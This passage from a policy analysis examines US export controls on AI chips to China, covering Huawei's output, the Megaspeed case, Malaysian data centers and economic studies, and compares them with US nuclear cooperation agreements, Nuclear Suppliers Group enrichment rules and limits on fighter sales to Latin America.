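| All other AI accelerators, including Huawei's | 1,016,000 | Nearly +80% |
| Total | 2,008,000 | About +5% |

NVIDIA's share of the market was 34 percent, compared with the 55 percent that The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reported for all of 2025. IDC didn't specify which NVIDIA chips it counted. H20 sales had nearly stopped by then and H200 deliveries had barely begun, so the 678,000 chips were probably mostly weaker cards, along with some smuggled ones.

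Unit counts make Huawei look stronger than it is. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as NVIDIA in 2026. Its main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that supply data to a processor quickly. The United States tightened controls on its export to China in December 2024. No Chinese company can yet make it in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, and Huawei designs its own but doesn't disclose who manufactures it. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of NVIDIA's through 2028.

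Prices also point to a shortage. Huawei now quotes more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its most advanced accelerator card, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. The price of an older Huawei card rose from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000 within the year. Huawei expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. NVIDIA's data-center business takes in that much revenue in about ten days.

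Chinese companies still have a strong reason to get around the American rules. They are buying every domestic chip they can get, yet the price of a server with H200s in China has tripled.

### Foreign customers and Chinese models

The June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 gave customers outside the United States a reason to want a model that the US government can't shut off, such as one whose weights they download and run on their own machines. American chip controls had some influence on the models Chinese developers now offer. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 with NVIDIA's slowed-down H800s and relied on designs that need less computing, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).

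It is hard to tell from usage figures how many customers moved after June. Download counts are a poor measure of use because one company may download a model fifty times for testing while another serves a million people from a single copy. Companies that resell access to many models can count requests, but they don't see customers who run the weights privately, who are the most worried about a cutoff. Z.AI also released GLM-5.2 in June, so any rise in the use of Chinese models that month could reflect a better or cheaper product. The shutdown lasted 18 days, less time than many companies need to test a replacement.

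The shutdown plausibly pushed some customers toward Chinese models, but the size of the effect is unknown. American orders on access no longer reach any customers who left, so each order probably has less effect than the one before.

### NVIDIA's money and its lobbyists

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, complains that American controls forced the company to cede a $50 billion Chinese market to Huawei. Mathur reports that NVIDIA's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026. If Huang's figure is annual, it equals about 11 percent of NVIDIA's yearly sales at that quarter's rate. Licensed chip sales to China made up 2 percent of the quarter's revenue.

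NVIDIA can do without its China revenue for now, but lobbying to protect it costs little. Last year Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American companies buy AI chips before sellers could offer them to China. NVIDIA led a lobbying campaign, backed by the White House, that got the measure removed from the annual defense bill. At a hearing on December 3, 2026, Banks told NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it, according to Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland. If Banks is right, the campaign cost about 0.2 percent of one quarter's licensed sales to China.

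BIS later adopted a weaker form of the priority for American buyers in Banks's bill. Its January 2026 rule has sellers certify that exports to China won't delay American orders. Congress would have had to pass another law to remove the bill's priority, but BIS can drop the certification at any time. NVIDIA also passed Chinese buyers' views on the license conditions to US officials.

The company's influence in Congress has since declined. Eastland reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three measures to this year's defense bill, which has not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of exported AI chips. The Match Act would press allied countries to restrict chipmaking equipment.

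An industry group that includes NVIDIA had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On November 30, three days before the hearing, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its processor-tracking software. NVIDIA probably prefers a system it designs to one that Congress specifies.

Other sellers depend more on China than NVIDIA does. ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from there. The Dutch government would have to ask ASML to give up much more than the US government asks of NVIDIA.

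### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore-based cloud company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025 it imported at least $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware, more than any other buyer in Southeast Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted AI chips to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls.

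NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, the same month BIS officials inspected the company in Singapore. The Commerce Department took another 17 months to add Megaspeed to the Entity List.

Publicity seems to have forced Commerce to blacklist Megaspeed. On November 8, 2026, news broke that Huang had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing calls the accusation groundless. Huang resigned on November 12. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then complained on television that Commerce had still not blacklisted Megaspeed. Commerce listed Megaspeed and six related firms on November 23, and NVIDIA's board reinstated Huang the same day. Democrats in the House are investigating whether NVIDIA influenced how Commerce handled the case.

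The delay was part of a wider pause. Commerce had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025, the month of the trade truce with China, although the rule behind the list had not changed. By June 2026 it had held back listings for more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*.

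Nobody has established how many of Megaspeed's chips, if any, went to China. The whole $4.6 billion would have bought about 170,000 H200s at $27,000 each, but that is an estimate of the company's purchases, not of diversion. Megaspeed could keep its chips in Southeast Asia and rent them to Chinese companies, which most lawyers considered legal until November 2026. One of the six related firms is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian unit. Alibaba says the subsidiary never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing.

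In 2025 NVIDIA attributed 22 percent of its global revenue to Singapore, while only 1 percent of its chips were used there. The gap shows where companies book their purchases, though people often misread it as evidence of smuggling. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained that most chips recorded as Singaporean sales go straight to their final destinations without entering the country, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Some of those chips may still have been smuggled, but the figures don't measure how many.

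### Countries that host the data centers

When Chinese companies couldn't import chips, they moved some of their spending to Southeast Asia. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, CNA reports. In the first nine months of 2026, data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of the investment it approved, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion), according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. Across all industries, American investors accounted for about 60 billion ringgit and Chinese investors for about 38 billion.

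A host government with those customers benefits from light scrutiny of them until Washington applies pressure. On November 12, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had no plans to investigate Megaspeed's local unit and couldn't see which law would apply if it bought chips for its own data centers, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Four days later, BIS announced its rule on rented computing power. By November 18, Malaysia was investigating the unit. On November 25, the country's second finance minister promised, "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

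Malaysia loses fairly little by complying. In the worst case modeled by CIMB, a Malaysian bank, a six-month disruption with a quarter of construction postponed would cut 2027 growth by 0.19 percentage points. The economy grew 5.5 percent in the latest quarter. Analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank expect demand to stay strong but to favor American customers and operators without links to China, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants*. Operators that serve Chinese clients will bear most of the loss.

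Malaysia has controlled the export and transit of powerful American AI chips since July 2025. It has now told operators not to host the blacklisted firms, lease space to them or provide them with services. Its planned disclosure law would require data centers to report their operators, locations, electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. Johari confirmed in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) that the requirement would cover only GPUs under US export controls. A data center that used only Chinese chips might therefore have no GPUs to report.

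Electricity data can reveal gross mismatches, such as a site that imported thousands of chips and draws hardly any power, but not how many chips a site has. Johari hasn't said whether operators must report serial numbers or admit inspectors, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

Singapore doesn't enforce American export controls, but it prosecutes false declarations under its own law and is working with Washington on a mechanism that would let US officials do their own enforcement. Wong acknowledged that Singapore doesn't have full information on where the chips end up, and he said Washington had not supplied everything his government asked for, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Because each government has only part of the information, diverted chips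 are hard to trace even when both governments want to trace them.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge* explains that the license exemption for American operators also disadvantages firms that have done nothing wrong, such as the Singaporean telecom company Singtel. Singtel expects little effect, however, because its AI service mainly serves public-sector and research customers in Singapore.

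### What economists have measured

Several studies compare goods or companies that came under US controls with similar ones that did not. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2007 rule that required a license for certain goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that a Chinese buyer would put them to military use. BIS had dropped 18 product categories from its draft of the rule and kept 59, so the dropped categories served as a natural comparison group.

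Chinese companies that had bought the restricted goods cut their imports of those goods from the United States by 89.5 percent relative to the comparison group. Their imports of the same goods from the whole world fell 55.4 percent, so other foreign suppliers did not make up the loss. The companies raised their research spending by 49.1 percent, and their domestic suppliers filed more than four times as many patent applications in the restricted technologies. Patent applications are better evidence of effort than of success, and the study can't show how good the replacements were.

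In *Throwing sand in the chips*, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) tracked monthly trade in 32 categories of chips, chipmaking equipment and materials through four rounds of US controls between 2020 and 2023. American chip exports to China fell by 21 percent, though the estimate is only weakly significant. Other countries' chip exports to China didn't change significantly on average, but their exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66.2 percent, or about $11.45 billion a year. The increase was 139 percent for the European Union and 65 percent for Japan. Taiwan, whose chip industry is closely tied to American companies, sold China fewer chips and less equipment.

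Foreign suppliers did little to replace the restricted chips, but they sold China more chipmaking machines. Those machines don't help Chinese AI companies this year, but they may help Huawei's manufacturers in three or four years.

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened when BIS put Chinese organizations on its restricted lists. The listed companies lost American suppliers and found Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. The share prices of the 156 affected American suppliers fell by an average of 2.5 percent relative to the market, or $130 billion altogether. Their revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent. These suppliers found no replacement customers at home or in friendly countries within three years.

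A new supplier isn't necessarily as good as the old one. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared companies on the Entity List with similar unlisted ones between 2012 and 2024. Listing cut a company's revenue by 58 percent, its employment by 33 percent and its assets by 36 percent, but generally didn't put it out of business. The data don't show whether listed companies moved work to new, unlisted affiliates, so part of the decline may be business that continued there. Even so, losses this large are hard to reconcile with easy substitution.

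### Controls or industrial policy

China was trying to replace foreign chips well before the United States restricted them. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, reducing dependence on foreign suppliers was already official policy when the United States acted against the telecom company ZTE in April 2018, which began the current series of semiconductor controls. The government's main chip investment fund put about $20 billion into its first phase and $28 billion into a second, which began in 2019.

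Bonnet and colleagues found that China's share of world chip production rose by up to 18 percentage points during 2023, which they attribute to factories planned years earlier. Beijing now requires companies that build new chip plants to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese makers, according to The Decoder's *China's semiconductor independence push*.

The 2007 study separates the two causes best, because Chinese industrial policy presumably favored the restricted goods and the dropped ones about equally. The control therefore probably caused the extra research on the restricted goods. But that rule covered products such as electrical machinery, at a time when Beijing spent far less on self-sufficiency, so the result can't be applied to Huawei in 2026 with any precision.

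The timing of Huawei's recent growth suggests that Beijing caused much of it. Huawei's shipments nearly doubled while Washington was approving H200 sales and China was holding back the imports. But American controls still kept out NVIDIA's best chips, which Beijing might have found harder to refuse. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* attributes the shift to Chinese suppliers in older types of chips to government pressure, better Chinese products and buyers' fear of future controls. The same causes probably apply to AI chips, though their relative importance is unknown.

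### Two readings of Huawei's growth

Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman who voted for strict controls on satellite exports in 1998, regrets them because they led foreign companies to build satellites without American parts. He argues in Townhall that controls on AI chips are repeating the mistake, with every refused sale helping to fund a competitor, and cites Huawei's 572,000 accelerators as proof.

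The opposite reading is that Huawei can't make enough chips to matter, so refusals gain time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from 5 percent of NVIDIA's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, because NVIDIA is growing faster. IDC's count for the first half of 2026 suggests that Huawei will fall well short of the two million.

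The backfill inequality, (1 − b)s ≥ m, can help to compare these readings if b is the share of the lost chips or computing power that other suppliers replace. The inequality holds when the harm, s, is at least 1/(1 − b) times the value of the sale, m.

| How to estimate b | b | Harm needed, as a multiple of the sale's value |
|---|---|---|
| Units shipped | 0.85 | 6.7 |
| Computing power | 0.6 | 2.5 |
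| Extra chips that one refusal brings about this year | Perhaps 0.1 | 1.1 |

The first row uses IDC's figures. NVIDIA's shipments fell by about 530,000 in a year, while shipments of accelerators other than GPUs, nearly all Chinese, rose by about 450,000. The second row assumes that without restrictions China would buy 11 percent of NVIDIA's output, in line with Huang's figure. Epoch AI's limit of 4 percent for Huawei implies just under 7 percent for all Chinese makers, if the others' chips are as powerful as Huawei's, and that is about 60 percent of the 11 percent. The third row is a guess based on the memory shortage. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, refusing an order for NVIDIA chips doesn't lead to many more Huawei chips this year.

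For a decision about one order, the last row is the most relevant, since the other two include chips that Huawei would have sold anyway. It leaves out the longer-term effect of today's sales helping to pay for future factories. But if the forecasts are right and the controls on memory and chipmaking equipment hold, Chinese output will fall further behind NVIDIA's until at least 2027, so b, measured in computing power, isn't obviously rising.

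The answer also depends on the buyer. A military laboratory that needs a thousand chips can get them from Huawei, so b is close to 1. A company that wants 100,000 of the best chips to train a leading model has no comparable supplier. Refusals therefore slow China's largest AI projects much more effectively than they keep AI out of particular weapons.

The value of the sale, m, may also be lower than its price. NVIDIA has more orders for its newest chips than it can fill, so it can use factory capacity that doesn't serve China to supply other buyers. If those buyers would pay 90 percent as much, a refusal costs NVIDIA only a tenth of the sale. The suppliers that Crosignani and colleagues studied couldn't replace their customers, but the study's data end around 2023, before the AI boom reached its present size. A slump in demand would raise m again and give NVIDIA more reason to lobby.

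### Which terms drive more business away

A blanket prohibition ends all lawful sales at once, so in the first year it drives away more business than case-by-case review. Over a longer period the difference may be small, because vague terms make companies give up sales that the rules allow. The 2007 rule still let exporters sell to civilian buyers, but many couldn't tell which Chinese companies had military ties, so they avoided the risk altogether. BIS offered to preapprove trusted buyers, but most Chinese companies couldn't meet its strict requirements. Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers were similarly cautious and also dropped Chinese customers that weren't on any list.

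Buyers react to uncertainty too. Suppose a Chinese company would have to spend 20 to adapt its software to Huawei's chips, and would lose 100 if American supplies stopped in the middle of a project. It should switch once it thinks the chance of a cutoff is above 20 percent. It stays with NVIDIA under steady licensing with a 5 percent risk, but switches if it thinks a trade dispute or a new minister has a 30 percent chance of ending its supply, even if officials have approved its order. The H20 went from legal to barred and back within about three months in 2025, and BIS approved 8 percent of what Alibaba requested and everything Tencent requested. The research firm DIGITIMES names the unstable supply of American chips as one cause of China's shift to domestic ones, along with government policy and the growth of data centers.

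Unpredictable restrictions also make investment riskier for NVIDIA's Chinese competitors. A Chinese chip factory might be profitable only if NVIDIA stays out of the market for five years. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that Washington reopens sales, the factory has a 59 percent chance of getting those five years. If the yearly chance is 40 percent, the factory's chance falls to 8 percent. A firm ban therefore protects Huawei's investors better than licensing that might loosen at any time. Beijing has largely removed this risk by restricting imports itself, so Chinese chipmakers can invest as if the American ban were permanent, whatever terms Washington sets.

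Announcing restrictions early can also send business to rivals. Chinese companies hurried to buy European and Japanese chipmaking equipment in 2023, partly because they expected those governments to adopt controls like the American ones. Bonnet and colleagues think this helps explain why other countries' equipment exports rose 74.2 percent after the November 2023 round, compared with 28 percent after the October 2022 round.

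No Southeast Asian government guarantees a market for Chinese chips, so American terms matter more there. An analyst at RHB Investment Bank expects chip orders for Malaysian data centers already under construction to remain largely intact for the next six to 12 months, despite the new license requirement. He thinks cloud providers may spread their orders for later projects among several chip suppliers.

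## What nuclear, arms and satellite exports show

The oldest American restrictions on AI chips date from 2022, so nobody knows how they will look after 15 or 20 years. The United States has restricted nuclear technology, combat aircraft and satellites for at least that long, sometimes with a blanket rule and sometimes by judging each buyer. In all three fields, some buyers could buy from other countries instead.

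### The nuclear gold standard

A country with nuclear power stations can buy its fuel abroad or make some of it at home. Two of the processes used to make fuel can also produce material for bombs. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that splits easily, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel.

About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, a plant that enriches uranium to 5 percent for reactor fuel removes about 860 of the other 993 atoms. Enriching it further to 20 percent removes another 105, and reaching the 90 percent typical of weapons removes only 27 more. A country that enriches uranium for its power stations has therefore already done most of the sorting needed for a bomb.

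American companies generally can't export reactors or reactor fuel to a country until its government has a "123 agreement" with the United States, named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) lists nine conditions that the law sets for partners without nuclear weapons. These include international inspection of all the partner's nuclear material and American consent before the partner enriches or reprocesses anything the United States supplied. The law doesn't require the partner to give up either process. Congress has 90 days of continuous session to review an agreement, which then takes effect unless Congress has enacted a resolution against it. Each export still needs its own license.

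The UAE went much further in the agreement that took effect on December 17, 2009. It promised that it "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory", wherever the uranium came from. If it breaks the promise, the United States can end cooperation and demand its materials and equipment back. The agreement runs until December 2039.

The UAE was the first partner to commit to forgoing enrichment and reprocessing, according to *A Realistic and Effective Policy on Sensitive Nuclear Activities* (Hibbs and McGoldrick, 2013). It had little use for either process because its nuclear program was small, and it knew that giving them up would make Washington more willing to cooperate with a country in a tense region. In return, the United States confirmed that no other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons would get better terms. If one does, the UAE can ask for talks on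 amending the agreement.

In 2010 a State Department spokesman called the agreement "the gold standard", and some members of Congress wanted to require the same promise from every new partner. The Obama administration spent more than three years deciding. It told Congress in January 2012 that it would judge each agreement on its merits. After members of Congress attacked that answer, it began another review, according to Varnum's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation as Nonproliferation*. By August 2012 negotiators were supposed to seek the promise in nearly all new agreements, and the Secretaries of State and Energy both had to approve any exception, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Negotiating Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (2012). In December 2013 the administration announced that it would not require the promise from every country.

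Supporters in Congress also failed to tighten the conditions. A bill to do so, sponsored by the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, passed that committee in April 2011, but the House Rules Committee kept it from a vote. The nuclear industry spent millions of dollars lobbying against such bills. The gold standard therefore became a lasting term in one agreement but never a general American rule.

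Ten agreements with other partners have taken effect since the December 2013 decision. Taiwan's 2014 agreement continued a ban on enrichment and reprocessing that the United States had enforced there for four decades. The Carnegie Endowment had predicted this two years earlier, citing Washington's "immense leverage" over Taiwan. Vietnam's 2014 agreement mentions only in its preamble that the country intends to buy its fuel on the international market. South Korea's 2015 agreement set up a high-level commission that could agree to let the country enrich uranium to less than 20 percent.

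The 2008 agreement with Turkey shows that officials could get tighter export controls without the gold standard. Varnum, who interviewed officials and experts in Ankara and Istanbul, concluded that Turkey would have refused to give up its right to enrich. But before the United States let the agreement take effect, eight years after the two governments signed it, Turkey joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export rules, and tightened its own export laws. A flat demand to give up enrichment would probably have ended the talks, and with them Washington's chance to press for these changes.

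### Would buyers go to Russia or France?

The administration's main argument against a universal gold standard was that buyers who disliked American terms would go to France or Russia, and the United States would lose both the sales and its influence over the buyers' programs. Two senior officials wrote in the January 2012 letter, reported in World Nuclear News' *USA balances trade and proliferation concerns* (2012), that both countries were competing hard for nuclear business and attached no such condition.

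General Electric and Westinghouse supplied about three dozen reactors to foreign utilities from the 1960s to the 1980s but only about ten in the following two decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries*, from December 2014. By then seven countries exported reactors. Vietnam had arranged to build its first ones with Russia and Japan, and Russia had agreed to supply the fuel and take it back after use. Vietnam didn't need an American agreement for any of this, and it refused to give up its right to enrich uranium.

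One of Varnum's replies is that officials made the same prediction about the 1978 law that introduced most of the present conditions, yet many countries signed agreements under it. This precedent is weaker than it looks because US partners had few alternatives in 1978. Until European plants opened in the late 1970s, the United States was the only non-communist supplier of enriched uranium. By 2014 it had 7 percent of the world's enrichment capacity.

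Many governments may want American approval more than American reactors. The UAE signed the strictest nuclear agreement any U.S. partner had accepted, then bought its reactors from South Korea. But the UAE also depends on the United States for its defense, and Jordan, which planned to buy French or Canadian reactors, would not accept the same terms.

A few supporters of the gold standard accepted that other sellers were a problem and wanted to pressure them into adopting it too. Henry Sokolski, a nonproliferation specialist, called this "our only option". One proposal would have barred foreign companies from the American nuclear market unless their governments required the same promise from buyers. Varnum doubts that France would have believed the threat, because American power stations also depend on foreign suppliers.

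Much of this debate treated reactors and enrichment plants as one good, though their markets are very different. Several countries will sell a reactor, so the chance that another supplier replaces a refused American one (b in the earlier calculation) is close to 1, but almost none will sell an enrichment plant. A country that rejected the gold standard and went to Russia would get a reactor and probably a long fuel contract, but no means of making the fuel itself. At worst, then, asking too much would lose sales and influence, which matters less than a new enrichment program.

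### What the nuclear suppliers agreed among themselves

India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, and the United States and other exporters set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group the following year. Under its guidelines, which aren't legally binding, members were to "exercise restraint" in transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology. The phrase set no test and named no forbidden buyers, leaving every decision to the seller. According to the Congressional Research Service, suppliers made no contractual transfers to additional countries under this policy. Hibbs and McGoldrick write, slightly more cautiously, that transfers to countries without the technology were extremely rare over more than three decades.

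This restraint has lasted longer than any other case here, and its wording was very vague. It lasted partly because suppliers benefited commercially from refusing. Only Russia, the United States and two European consortia sold enriched uranium to other countries, and the world had more enrichment capacity than it needed. A company that sold a customer an enrichment plant would have lost that customer's fuel purchases. NVIDIA gains no comparable benefit from refusing a Chinese buyer.

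Despite the restraint, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea acquired enrichment technology, partly through secret purchases. In 2004, after the covert supply network of the Pakistani official Abdul Qadeer Khan came to light, the United States proposed replacing the restraint with a ban on transfers to any country that didn't already have the technology.

The ban failed, and both sellers and buyers opposed it. Developing countries argued that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave them a right to peaceful technology, though few planned to use it. Canada, a large uranium producer, wanted to keep the option of enriching its own. At each annual summit from 2004 to 2007, the Group of Eight, a club of large industrial countries, instead announced a one-year halt to new transfers. As with the coffee agreements, governments renewed a short commitment while they argued about a permanent one.

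The United States gave up on the ban in 2008 and accepted written criteria, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted in June 2011 after seven years of negotiation. A buyer must now be a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in good standing, accept full international inspections, protect its facilities and control its own exports. The seller must build any enrichment plant as a "black box", which the buyer can operate but not copy.

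Members compromised to agree on the criteria. Under a 2008 draft, sellers would have considered whether a plant might destabilize the buyer's region and whether the buyer had a credible reason to want one. Turkey objected to the regional test, and the final text omits both tests, though sellers should still weigh "any relevant factors". Members also wanted buyers to accept the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look for undeclared activity. Argentina and Brazil refused to sign it, so under the final text a regional inspection system like theirs can serve instead for now.

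Written criteria give a buyer grounds to challenge a refusal. Under the 2011 text, a country can argue that it meets every condition, whereas the earlier standard of "restraint" contained no test it could claim to have passed. Sellers may still refuse, but they have to explain why.

The group also made a large exception for India. Its rules had barred members from selling India reactors, because India has nuclear weapons and has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2008, at Washington's request, the members exempted India from the requirement to put all its nuclear facilities under inspection. Congress had already exempted it from parts of American law in a special act in 2006. India still doesn't qualify for enrichment technology, because the 2011 criteria require treaty membership.

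Supporters of the deal expected it to bring American reactor sales, but no American company has sold India a reactor since, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington organization that campaigns for arms limits. The exception was also hard to limit to India. The United States let India reprocess American-supplied fuel in dedicated plants, as it had already done for Japan and the European Union's nuclear agency, and South Korea then cited such permissions in its own demands. China has sold Pakistan more reactors since joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, arguing that an older contract covers them. The rule requiring full inspections still applies to all other countries.

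### South Korea and Saudi Arabia

For more than a decade after choosing case-by-case terms in 2013, the United States used them to refuse permission for enrichment in the two hardest cases. South Korea asked for permission for years, and successive administrations denied its requests, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*. Saudi Arabia negotiated for more than ten years without reaching a 123 agreement because it wouldn't give up enrichment or sign the Additional Protocol.

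Both refusals ended in November 2025. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors in South Korea* (2025) quotes a joint U.S.-South Korean fact sheet in which Washington supports "the process that will lead to" Korean enrichment and reprocessing. Days later the White House announced a framework for nuclear cooperation with Saudi Arabia. No law had changed. Officials reversed their earlier decisions under the December 2013 policy, which already allowed them to do so.

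The change was part of a larger push for exports. A May 2025 executive order directed officials to negotiate at least 19 nuclear agreements by the end of 2028, in addition to the 26 in force. Mintz and Sharp (2026), in *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks*, warn that negotiators may make concessions on enrichment to close deals by that deadline.

South Korea has gained little in practice so far. The existing agreement still requires American consent, and officials held only one round of talks on revising it, in June 2026. They planned a second for July but hadn't set a date by October 1, according to The Korea Times' *Korea expects faster progress in security talks with US following investment announcement* (2026). At the end of that month, a presidential official said the follow-up talks were on hold, according to The Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US agreement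 into action* (2026). A Korean deputy minister has described the talks as closely linked to investment, and Seoul has promised to invest $350 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. The written promise changed quickly, but a year later South Korea still lacks the consent it needs.

Saudi Arabia got more in the agreement that its energy minister and the American energy secretary signed in July 2026, which opens a path to uranium enrichment in several steps. The two countries will first spend two years on a joint study. Enrichment could then go ahead at up to 5 percent if both governments agree in writing, and at up to 20 percent after a second study. The agreement doesn't require the Additional Protocol, and international inspectors would get extra access only to sites where the two countries work together.

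Congress had tried to prevent this last concession. A 2019 law bars the President from sending Congress the required assessment of a new agreement if the partner has no Additional Protocol in force, unless the President first reports to Congress on why the agreement serves American interests and waits 90 days. The Trump administration gave its reasons publicly in a November 2025 report and submitted the agreement nine months later.

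Specialists disagree about how much Washington gave away. *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (War on the Rocks, 2026) points out that the study must weigh the risk of weapons proliferation as well as cost, and that the agreement bars the transfer of certain design secrets. The Arms Control Association argues that a study can't remove the risk of giving the technology to a government whose crown prince has said it would match an Iranian bomb. The agreement's text supports both views. Washington can still refuse at each step, but until 2025 it refused Saudi Arabia before any study began.

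It is unclear whether the agreement allows Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium on its own. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that if the study comes out against enrichment, Saudi Arabia can pursue it alone or with another country after ten years. The Egyptian news site El Balad reported that Matthew Napoli, a senior American nonproliferation official, said in October that independent enrichment would breach the agreement. Two confidential side letters may contain the answer.

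Supporters again argued that Russia or China would help Saudi Arabia if the United States didn't. The Arms Control Association replies that both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, that neither has given Saudi Arabia enrichment technology despite existing nuclear ties, and that Russia prefers to sell fuel for the lifetime of its reactors. This reply is persuasive about enrichment but not about reactors, because Saudi Arabia has asked four companies, one each from Russia, China, France and South Korea, to bid for its first two.

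If the United States supplies an enrichment plant, other suppliers may feel freer to do the same. American officials could claim that the deal fits the 2011 criteria. Until an Additional Protocol is in place, the clause written for Argentina and Brazil accepts other "appropriate safeguards agreements" that the international inspectors' board approves, and that board has to approve the Saudi arrangement. Members wrote the clause to satisfy two countries with a long record of joint inspections, but it could also help Saudi Arabia, which has no such record.

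The U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement is due to take effect later in December 2026, though the Congress that meets in January could still hinder it, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). President Trump has said that the agreement depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized Israel, but the text contains no such condition. Once the agreement is in force, the UAE can ask Washington to revisit the UAE's promise not to enrich uranium. That promise has lasted 17 years, and the Saudi agreement is now the most likely thing to end it.

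### Combat aircraft for Latin America

In May 1977 President Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would treat arms sales as an exception and would not be the first to bring newly developed advanced weapons into a region. The policy exempted NATO members and a few other allies. In Latin America, officials applied it as a ban on advanced fighter aircraft.

Washington could also block some foreign sales of weapons with American parts, much as American chip rules reach foreign factories. Early in 1977 it stopped Israel from selling Ecuador the Kfir fighter, which had an American engine. Ecuador bought French Mirage F1s instead, and Washington had no legal means of stopping that sale because the Mirage had a French engine. Carter had hoped other suppliers would join him, but talks with the Soviet Union on limiting arms sales collapsed in late 1978.

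President Ronald Reagan replaced Carter's policy in July 1981 with one that judged each sale on its merits. His administration soon agreed to sell Venezuela 24 F-16s, then among the best fighters in the world. After that exception, the United States kept refusing comparable aircraft to the rest of Latin America for another 15 years. The restriction therefore lasted about twenty years in practice, although Carter's written rule was in force for only four.

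Latin American governments could buy from other sellers throughout. Peru bought Mirage 2000s from France in the 1980s and second-hand MiG-29s from Belarus in 1996. The restriction failed on the third measure of durability, how long buyers went without the capability, for any country with enough money. Few countries had enough, particularly during the region's debt crisis of the 1980s. The policy therefore blocked few orders, and American manufacturers had little to gain from changing it, which probably helped it last.

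In the 1990s, Chile was shopping for new fighters and American manufacturers wanted the order, so keeping the policy could mean losing the sale. On August 1, 1997, the Clinton administration announced that it would consider advanced weapons sales to Latin America case by case. Critics predicted an arms race. Chile agreed to buy ten F-16s in 2002, but its neighbors didn't rush to make similar purchases.

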